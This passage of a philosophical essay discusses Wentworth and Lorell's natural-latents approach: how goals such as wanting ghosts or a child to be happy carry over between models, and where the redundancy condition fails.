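The approach gives a sensible result for ghosts. If people in two villages tell similar ghost stories, an accurate model has to explain the similarity, but a shared legend can do that, so a model without ghosts can predict the stories just as well as one with them. The legend may even be a natural latent, but the believer wanted ghosts to be happy, and the better model has no variable for that goal to carry over to.

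The approach explains how two agents can share the concept of survival better than it explains which child Alice means. Somebody first has to choose the mother and the register in the right village, and Alice still needs something like the causal chain through the leaflet for that. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words go with which natural latents in which parts of the world.

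Some goals also concern facts that fail the redundancy condition. Suppose Alice wants the child to be happy, and the child is miserable but hides it so well that nobody could tell from anything she says or does. No two separate parts of the world outside the child's head reveal how she feels, so the theorem can't guarantee that a doctor's model has a variable for it. Alice still hasn't got what she wanted, because the child is miserable.
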